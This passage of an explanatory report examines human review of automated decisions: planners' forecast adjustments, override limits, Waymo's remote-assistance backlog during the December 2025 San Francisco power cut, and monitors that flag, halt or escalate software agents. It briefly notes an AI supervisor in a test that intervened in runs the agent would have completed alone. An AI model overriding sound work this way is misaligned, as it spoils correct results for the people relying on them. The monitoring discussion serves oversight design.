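| Picks the same directions but adjusts twice as far | −12, +12, −12, −12 | −2, +2, −2, −22 | 124 |

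The last planner gets the direction right three times out of four but still makes the forecasts worse on this measure, because the one mistake is so large. Planners with real knowledge can still do harm by overstating its implications.

### Sixty thousand company forecasts

Planners were adjusting forecasts long before AI ordering systems. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies whose planners adjusted the output of statistical software. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while smaller ones often reduced accuracy. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones.

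An earlier paper on the same four companies, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, shows how often planners at the three manufacturers picked the right direction:

| Adjustment | Smaller half | Larger half |
|---|---|---|
| Upward | 55% | 74% |
| Downward | 63% | 79% |

A small upward adjustment was therefore little better than chance. The researchers considered whether planners had only misjudged the timing, for example by expecting a promotion to raise sales a month earlier than it did. If so, the following month's adjustments should usually have been right, but a third of them were also in the wrong direction.

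Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, attribute the upward errors to optimism, including the enthusiasm of colleagues in sales and marketing. They suggest that large adjustments do better because planners need courage to make them and so wait for a good reason. Planners seemed to make some of the small adjustments to show that they were still doing their job. At the food manufacturer, they changed 91% of the software's forecasts.

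Adjustments at the three manufacturers reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points. If the companies had allowed only downward adjustments, the reduction would have been more than 20 points. Fildes and Goodwin do not recommend banning upward adjustments, which would be unrealistic for most companies because planners couldn't prepare for a promotion that the software didn't know about.

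At the fourth company, a retailer, planners' upward adjustments doubled the average error from 32% to 65%. But many of the planners were estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, which is a higher number than the most likely sales. Scoring them on accuracy would count many deliberate safety margins as false corrections. The retailer still had a problem, because it called both kinds of number a "forecast" and never worked out how large the margin should be.

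### Newer evidence from the field

In the 2025 experiment, merchants at a spare-parts chain increased profitability by 4.92% compared with full automation, the opposite of the 2020 result. They adjusted the forecast that an inventory algorithm used to calculate stock, whereas the merchants in 2020 overruled the tool's final recommendation.

This difference may explain the contrast, because a merchant who adjusts a forecast can add what she knows about demand and still let the algorithm account for the cost of holding stock. But neither experiment compared the two kinds of override, and the decisions also differed in other ways, so this explanation is only plausible.

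In both experiments, merchants helped with growth products. In 2025, these made up only 521 of the 17,476 products, but adjustments reduced the average squared forecast error on them by about 60%. Adjustments made almost no difference to this error on established products.

The profits were just as concentrated. When Kesavan and colleagues ranked products by gross margin, the total profit on a product's sales in the previous year, two-thirds of the benefit came from the top tenth. In the groups between the 20th and 40th percentiles, adjustments reduced profit. By the researchers' figures, merchants would have gained about 7% more by adjusting only the top 30% of products than they did by reviewing everything. That estimate relies on hindsight, since a company would have to choose the cut-off before it saw the results.

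A larger collection of forecasts is less encouraging. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products. It found little evidence that planners made good use of information the algorithm lacked. Planners seemed instead to respond to irrelevant or low-value cues. These findings are consistent with the profits in the spare-parts experiment, because a company can gain from a few valuable corrections even if most of the others achieve nothing.

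### What one review is worth

The value of having a person review one automated decision is roughly

*value = p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·C − c*

Here *p* is the chance that the decision is wrong, *d* is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and *L* is the loss avoided by catching one. The reviewer also changes a share *f* of the correct decisions, at a cost *C* each time. Every review costs *c*.

Suppose a planner catches 40% of the wrong orders, which saves £100 each time. She also spoils 5% of the sound orders, at a cost of £20 each, and each review takes 50p of her time. With these invented numbers, the value depends on how often the system is wrong:

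| Orders that are wrong | Gain from errors caught | Loss from false corrections | Cost of review | Value per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | £0.40 | £0.99 | £0.50 | −£1.09 |
| 5% | £2.00 | £0.95 | £0.50 | +£0.55 |
| 20% | £8.00 | £0.80 | £0.50 | +£6.70 |

The planner is equally good at her job in all three rows. Her reviews lose money when the system is nearly always right and start to save money once it gets about 3.7% of orders wrong. A company that measured her work in a quiet year, with an error rate of 1%, would have good reason to stop the reviews. If a supplier then failed or customers changed their habits, and the error rate rose to 20%, the company would lose £6.70 on every order she no longer checked.

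That last figure is based on the same *d* and *f* as before, but both may also change when conditions shift. She might catch more errors because a sudden shortage is easy to see, or fewer because her experience comes from the old conditions. If she catches only 10% of the errors and spoils 15% of the sound orders, a review is worth −£0.90 even with an error rate of 20%.

Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* offers some evidence that managers make larger adjustments when an AI system performs poorly, and that they react more to its errors than to those of a traditional system. The evidence comes from two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a retailer. Larger adjustments help if the fault persists, but they make false corrections more expensive if it was only a single bad week.

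How often false corrections happen and how much harm they do need to be measured separately. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a test of AI systems that supervise other AI agents, includes 25 runs in which the agent would have succeeded unaided. One supervisor intervened in eight of them but did almost no harm, because its interventions were mostly refunds or emails that replaced the agent's own. A planner who changes a sound order may do far more harm.

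The potential loss also varies between decisions. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Humans-in-the-loop forecasting* (2019) points out that frequent, short-range forecasts leave less time for adjustment and benefit less from it. An hour spent on next year's warehouse capacity may therefore be worth more than an hour spent on tomorrow's milk order.

A company can find out whether reviews are profitable without estimating every term. It can ignore a random share of overrides, as the car-parts retailer did, and compare the resulting profits with those from the overrides it applies. The difference is the gain from errors caught minus the loss from false corrections. At the car-parts retailer, the overrides lowered profits even before counting the merchants' time.

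### Limiting and guiding overrides

If a few overrides produce most of the benefit, a company might try to keep those and discourage the rest. Fildes and Goodwin recommended limiting adjustments in another 2007 article, *Against Your Better Judgment?*, and more recent experiments have tested ways to do it.

In *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 553 workers at a Chinese vending-machine company to three groups. One group could not override the restocking system, one could override it freely, and one could reduce the order for at most two products per machine.

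| Rule | Change in stock | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|
| Free overrides | −1.95% | −1.19% |
| At most two reductions per machine | −1.28% | No harm found |

The limit worked because workers chose better products to override. The gains were largest for experienced workers and growth-stage products, which fits the results from the car-parts chain. The workers needed no extra training, so the rule is easy to introduce.

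Another approach is to block overrides that are likely to be bad. At the online fashion retailer Zalando, algorithms set most prices, and managers can override them. *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing*, by Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, reports two experiments on these overrides, covering more than 700,000 products. In one, the company used a forecast of profit margins to find overrides that would probably perform poorly. Blocking them significantly increased profits. The experiment tested only pricing, but the method could also work for stock orders.

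A company can also use planners' knowledge without letting them set the forecast themselves. In human-guided learning, a planner tells the system that a special event is coming, and the algorithm estimates its effect. According to Walton College's *Using Automation as a Tool in Forecasting*, this performed very well for a method that needs so little input from the planner, though it was not the most accurate one tested. In a related method, the planner also estimates the strength of the signal. van Hove (2024), in *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting*, reports that this method outperformed letting planners adjust forecasts freely, both in the laboratory and in most cases in the field.

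The company can also let planners adjust forecasts freely, then use software to correct for their usual errors. If upward adjustments are usually too large, for instance, the software can shrink them. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets found that a procedure of this kind improved the adjusted forecasts.

#### When the system meets something new

All of these designs weaken a safeguard that matters most when the system is badly wrong. In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca describe unsupervised pricing algorithms. One priced a textbook at $23 million. A separate fault put thousands of products on sale for a penny, and some small sellers lost up to £100,000.

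A limit on overrides can still leave room to correct a rare disaster. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) analyses people who have a fixed number of overrides to use over time. When most overrides bring modest gains and a few bring very large ones, the best strategy is to save overrides for the exceptional cases. This works if those cases arrive one at a time. But if a cold spell ruins the sales of 15 drinks in one vending machine, a worker who can reduce only two orders must leave the other 13 uncorrected. A surge of requests can similarly overwhelm the staff who assist driverless taxis.

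The other designs have a different weakness because they learn from the past. A model that blocks bad overrides may block a good one if its training data included nothing like the current market. Software that shrinks optimistic adjustments would also shrink a justified one during a real surge in demand. An algorithm that estimates the effect of an event needs data from similar events, which a new store doesn't have for its first heatwave.

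A company could lift the limits when the system's recent errors rise well above their usual level, or when a planner reports a situation that is new to the system. The rise in errors would appear only after the store had lost some sales. A planner's report could come sooner, but planners who dislike the limits would have a reason to report too many emergencies. The company could check for this by ignoring a few emergency overrides at random, but few managers would agree to that when stock is already low.

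## Remote staff helping driverless taxis during a power cut

A stock planner chooses which of the system's decisions to look at, whereas a driverless taxi's software usually starts the exchange by sending a question to a remote worker when its confidence is low. This process, called escalation, lets a small staff support a large fleet as long as the cars don't all need help at once.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity and many of its traffic signals dark. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Its remote staff fell behind in answering the cars' requests about the dark signals, and some cars waited at junctions.

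### How remote assistance works

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site where the traffic cones are in an unusual arrangement. The exchange goes roughly like this:

1. The car's software cannot tell which lane the cones are meant to close, so it sends a question.
2. A remote worker sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video.
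3. The worker indicates which lane is closed. In harder cases, the worker can ask the car to use a particular lane or propose a path around an obstacle.
4. The software compares the answer with what the car now detects, and follows or rejects it.

The software controls the driving throughout. In a February 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, Waymo says it has never used remote driving and the software resolves the vast majority of its requests for help before a worker responds. After answering a request from one car, a worker returns to a pool and takes the next request, which may come from another city.

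Nobody watches a particular car, so the arrangement depends on the software detecting when it needs help and on remote staff giving correct answers. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation of an incident in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote worker, and the software's ability to reject bad advice did not prevent the mistake.

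According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote workers were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The company reports that a signal takes a median of 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and a US centre, and 250 milliseconds for centres abroad. These figures exclude the time a request waits for a free worker and the time the worker takes to answer it. Waymo's letter gives only an average of "a matter of seconds" for the whole exchange.

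All seven companies refused to tell the senator's office how often their staff step in, so outsiders cannot work out how close to capacity the staff are on an ordinary day.

### What happened on 20 December

The two most detailed accounts are filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxi services. Waymo (2026) answered the commission's questions on 30 January. Two weeks later, the city's transport agency, SFMTA, filed *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which it wrote with the police, fire and emergency management departments.

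| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | The first signals go dark, and for some hours the cars have no notable trouble with them | Waymo |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation that caused the outage and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic | SFMTA |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because some of its own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
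| About 3 p.m. | Emergency dispatchers begin calling Waymo's hotline for first responders | SFMTA |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests from the cars rise well above normal, and answers take longer | Waymo |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late | SFMTA |
| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls about a car blocking a street near a fire, and is still on hold ten minutes later | SFMTA |
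| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up the parking and recall of its cars | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of problem cars than at any other time that day | SFMTA |
| Next day | Waymo resumes service except where the power is still off | Waymo |

#### What Waymo says

The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They sometimes also send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for a reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the outage, attributes the delays to a "concentrated spike" in these requests and reports that the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. This figure is a poor measure of delay, because a car that waited ten minutes before crossing could also count as a success.

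In its filing, Waymo reported 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. In more than 96% of them, the car drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the car in the rest. The total may include cars held up in ordinary traffic rather than by dark signals. The county transport authority, SFCTA, describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this confuses stops with cars. The 829 cars averaged just under two stops each.

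Waymo at first refused to say how many robotaxis had stalled. When state officials pressed the company at a conference on 9 January, its representative cited trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo later filed totals but not the length or location of each stop, so the city still cannot tell how many cars stopped near a fire station or on a bus route.

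#### What others established

Reporters had evidence of the stalled cars before Waymo published its explanation. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) described videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

City records list 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one vehicle was 41 minutes late. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

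Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city documented at least four incidents in which they did so. The city thinks its own count is too low, because staff put emergencies ahead of paperwork. It also acknowledges that it cannot easily separate the harm done by the stalled cars from that done by the power cut.

The phone network's role in the late confirmations is unclear. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks. In an email quoted by LightSource, a Waymo spokesperson partly blamed "local connectivity" for the late confirmations, but in its blog post and filing the company attributed them only to the number of requests. More staff would not have helped any cars that could not get a connection.

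Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The timeline gives his view some support. About five hours passed between the first traffic signals going dark and the surge in requests, and almost another hour passed before Waymo suspended the service.

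### Why so many cars asked at once

On an ordinary day, driverless taxis need help for unrelated reasons, such as an odd set of cones or a fire engine, so one car's request doesn't make another's more likely. Suppose each of 800 cars has a 1% chance of sending a request in any given minute. Staff would receive an average of eight requests a minute, and more than 20 in the same minute only about once a week. A staff that can answer 20 a minute would therefore seem to have ample spare capacity.

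A power cut gives every car the same problem at once, so their requests for help are correlated. If each car's chance of asking rises to 10%, the staff receive about 80 requests a minute until conditions change. These numbers are invented, but they show why a long record of quick answers is weak evidence of how staff will cope in an emergency.

As a fleet grows, random variation in independent requests shrinks relative to the total, so a company can safely employ fewer remote staff per car on ordinary days. But a surge with a common cause, such as a power cut, grows in proportion to the fleet. If the fleet doubles and the staff grows by half, ordinary service may be as quick as before while the backlog in the next power cut is much worse.

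Stalled cars can also create more work by blocking other cars. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars before the ones behind them could move. A system that treats every request as independent may have staff answer blocked cars before the cars blocking them.

The power cut also hit Waymo's own facilities and raised the number of 911 calls by about 40%, so the people who might have dealt with the stalled cars were unusually busy.

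### How quickly a queue grows

Suppose 40 remote workers each answer two requests a minute, so together they can answer 80. If 120 requests arrive each minute, the queue grows by 40 a minute and reaches 1,200 after half an hour. The last request in the queue then waits 1,200 ÷ 80 = 15 minutes. For a surge of any length, the wait at the end is

*wait = length of surge × (arrivals per minute − capacity per minute) / capacity per minute*

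The workers in this example still take 30 seconds over each request, so a manager who tracks only the time spent on each answer would see nothing wrong. A smaller excess of requests causes a much shorter wait. With 88 arrivals a minute instead of 120, a request that arrives at the end of half an hour waits three minutes.

The queue also outlasts the surge. If arrivals fall to 20 a minute, the workers need another 20 minutes to clear the 1,200 requests. Such a delay could help explain why the city received most of its reports after Waymo had suspended the service, although gridlock could also explain it.

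A real queue would be shorter than this one. A car waiting for an answer sends no new question about the same junction, so a queue of 1,200 would need about 1,200 waiting cars, more than Waymo had in the area. Some cars also resolve their own questions and leave the queue. But waiting does harm well before 15 minutes. Under the timing condition for corrections, a car at a busy junction may have a minute or two before it blocks somebody.

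### Four ways to shorten or survive the queue

| Remedy | Effect in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More staff | 60 workers keep up with 120 requests a minute if they are there from the start | Trained people may not be available at short notice |
| Fewer requests | Halving the requests to 60 a minute from the start prevents the queue | The cars lose a check that they sometimes need |
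| A safe default while waiting | The queue still reaches 1,200, but the cars wait out of the way | A car in gridlock may have nowhere to go |
| New rules during the event | A change after five minutes can stop the queue at 200 | Somebody has to recognise the event early |

Extra staff are most useful before a queue forms. If 20 more people start work after half an hour, the queue stays at 1,200, because 60 workers can only keep up with new arrivals. With 80 workers, the queue would clear in another half hour. A company cannot hire the extra workers that evening, because Waymo's workers must pass a certification test for each kind of task, and Motional, another driverless-car company, trains its workers for about 60 days. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's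 *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

Asking the existing staff to work faster is risky. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) reviews research showing that people under time pressure pay attention to fewer cues and often put speed before accuracy. A worker who has confirmed a hundred dark traffic signals in a row may also develop the approval fatigue seen among programmers, and miss a pedestrian in the road at a junction.

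A car waiting for an answer usually stops by default, which is cautious for one car but harmful when dozens do it. Waymo told the senator's office that a car without a stable connection looks for a safe place to pull over. On 20 December, however, some cars waiting for a late answer stayed where they were. A time limit could close this gap by making the car treat a minute without an answer as a lost connection. The car would still need to find a space at the kerb, and might have to cross the junction to reach it.

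Changing the rules during an event can reduce the number of requests, but the queue clears much faster if the company makes the change early. If it halves the rate of new requests after five minutes, when 200 are waiting, the staff clear the queue in ten more minutes. If it waits half an hour, they need another hour.

Neerincx and colleagues recommend preparing for such peaks by forecasting the workload and rehearsing set routines, which they compare to a sports team's plays. A routine for traffic signals that have lost power might have one person stop new trips into the area while another calls in staff and a third answers the fire department. These guidelines come from a literature review and two expert workshops, and the researchers did not test them in an emergency.

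### What Waymo changed

Waymo's filing describes two changes in place by the end of January 2026. The company receives an automatic alert when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase, and it can mark a whole region as blacked out. The mark gives every car there more context, so the cars send fewer confirmation requests. One decision can then replace hundreds of separate answers, but a mistaken mark would affect every car in the region.

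These changes reduce requests and help the company update its rules during an event, but staffing is less clear. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, Waymo's Chinmay Jain told a city hearing on 2 March that the company has systems that can "increase the supply of remote assistance" as demand rises. If those systems were already running in December, they did not keep up. The improvements listed in the filing do not include a new default for a car waiting for an answer, or more people on the hotline for first responders.

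The hotline had already failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text. The changes may prevent some of these calls by reducing the number of stalled cars, but a dispatcher with a blocked ambulance would still have to get through to the hotline.

The later evidence does not settle whether the changes work, because the reported disruptions had other causes:

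- On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*.
- On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets around San Francisco Bay. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that the company followed the storm in advance, reduced its fleet and then paused the service at about 11 a.m. One car still blocked a flooded junction, and another was disabled elsewhere.

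Waymo acted earlier in the flood than in the power cut, which is encouraging, but storms are forecast, unlike substation fires. The fleet has also grown, to more than 4,000 cars according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company. The summary also reports that San Francisco now uses geofences, or virtual boundaries, to keep robotaxis out of large events.

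The city has asked regulators to require emergency plans that grow with each company's fleet, and joint exercises to test them. Waymo could also replay December's requests in a simulation with its current fleet and staff, and publish the longest wait. This would provide better evidence than waiting for the next power cut.

### When a software agent should flag, halt or escalate

Teams that use software agents face a similar choice about when to involve a person. Partnership on AI, a group of companies, researchers and civil society organisations, published *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* in September 2025. The paper recommends automated monitors that track an agent's actions as they happen and can flag something unusual, halt the agent or escalate to a person.

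How strong the monitoring should be depends on the stakes of an action, on whether someone can reverse it, and on what the agent's design allows it to do, such as choosing its own tools. Sending money and deleting records are irreversible in this scheme, whereas work in a test environment is reversible. For the agent that prepares refunds at the electricity supplier, the rules might look like this:

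| What the monitor detects | Stakes | Reversible? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd wording in a draft letter | Low | Yes | Flag it for later review and continue |
| A command to overwrite the customer payment records | High | No | Halt the agent before the command runs |
| A refund ten times the usual size | High | No, once the bank has paid it | Hold that refund, escalate it and continue with the others |

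Only the last response needs a person soon, and the rest of the work can continue meanwhile. If a team escalated all three, its reviewers would use up their attention on letters. Partnership on AI warns that a poorly calibrated monitor can overwhelm people or miss critical failures.

Software agents can also send many requests at once for the same reason. If a bank changes its file format overnight, 500 agents may each escalate the same error at nine o'clock. A monitor that groups identical errors would let one person make one decision for all 500, much as Waymo can now mark a region. The person would need to check that the cases are alike, because a wrong decision would affect all of them.

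Software agents differ from driverless cars in several ways. A payment agent that halts before a transfer can often wait for hours without harm, but a car that stops in the road is an obstacle to people who never chose to use it, and nobody can undo a 40-minute delay to an ambulance. Some software is more like the car, such as an agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records and leaves doctors unable to open them.

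Waymo's remote workers give advice that the car's software can reject, but a person who accepts a software agent's approval prompt usually authorises the action itself, so a careless answer can directly cause harm. The number of cars in an area also limits how many can need help, whereas a company can start thousands of agents in minutes without adding staff to handle their requests.
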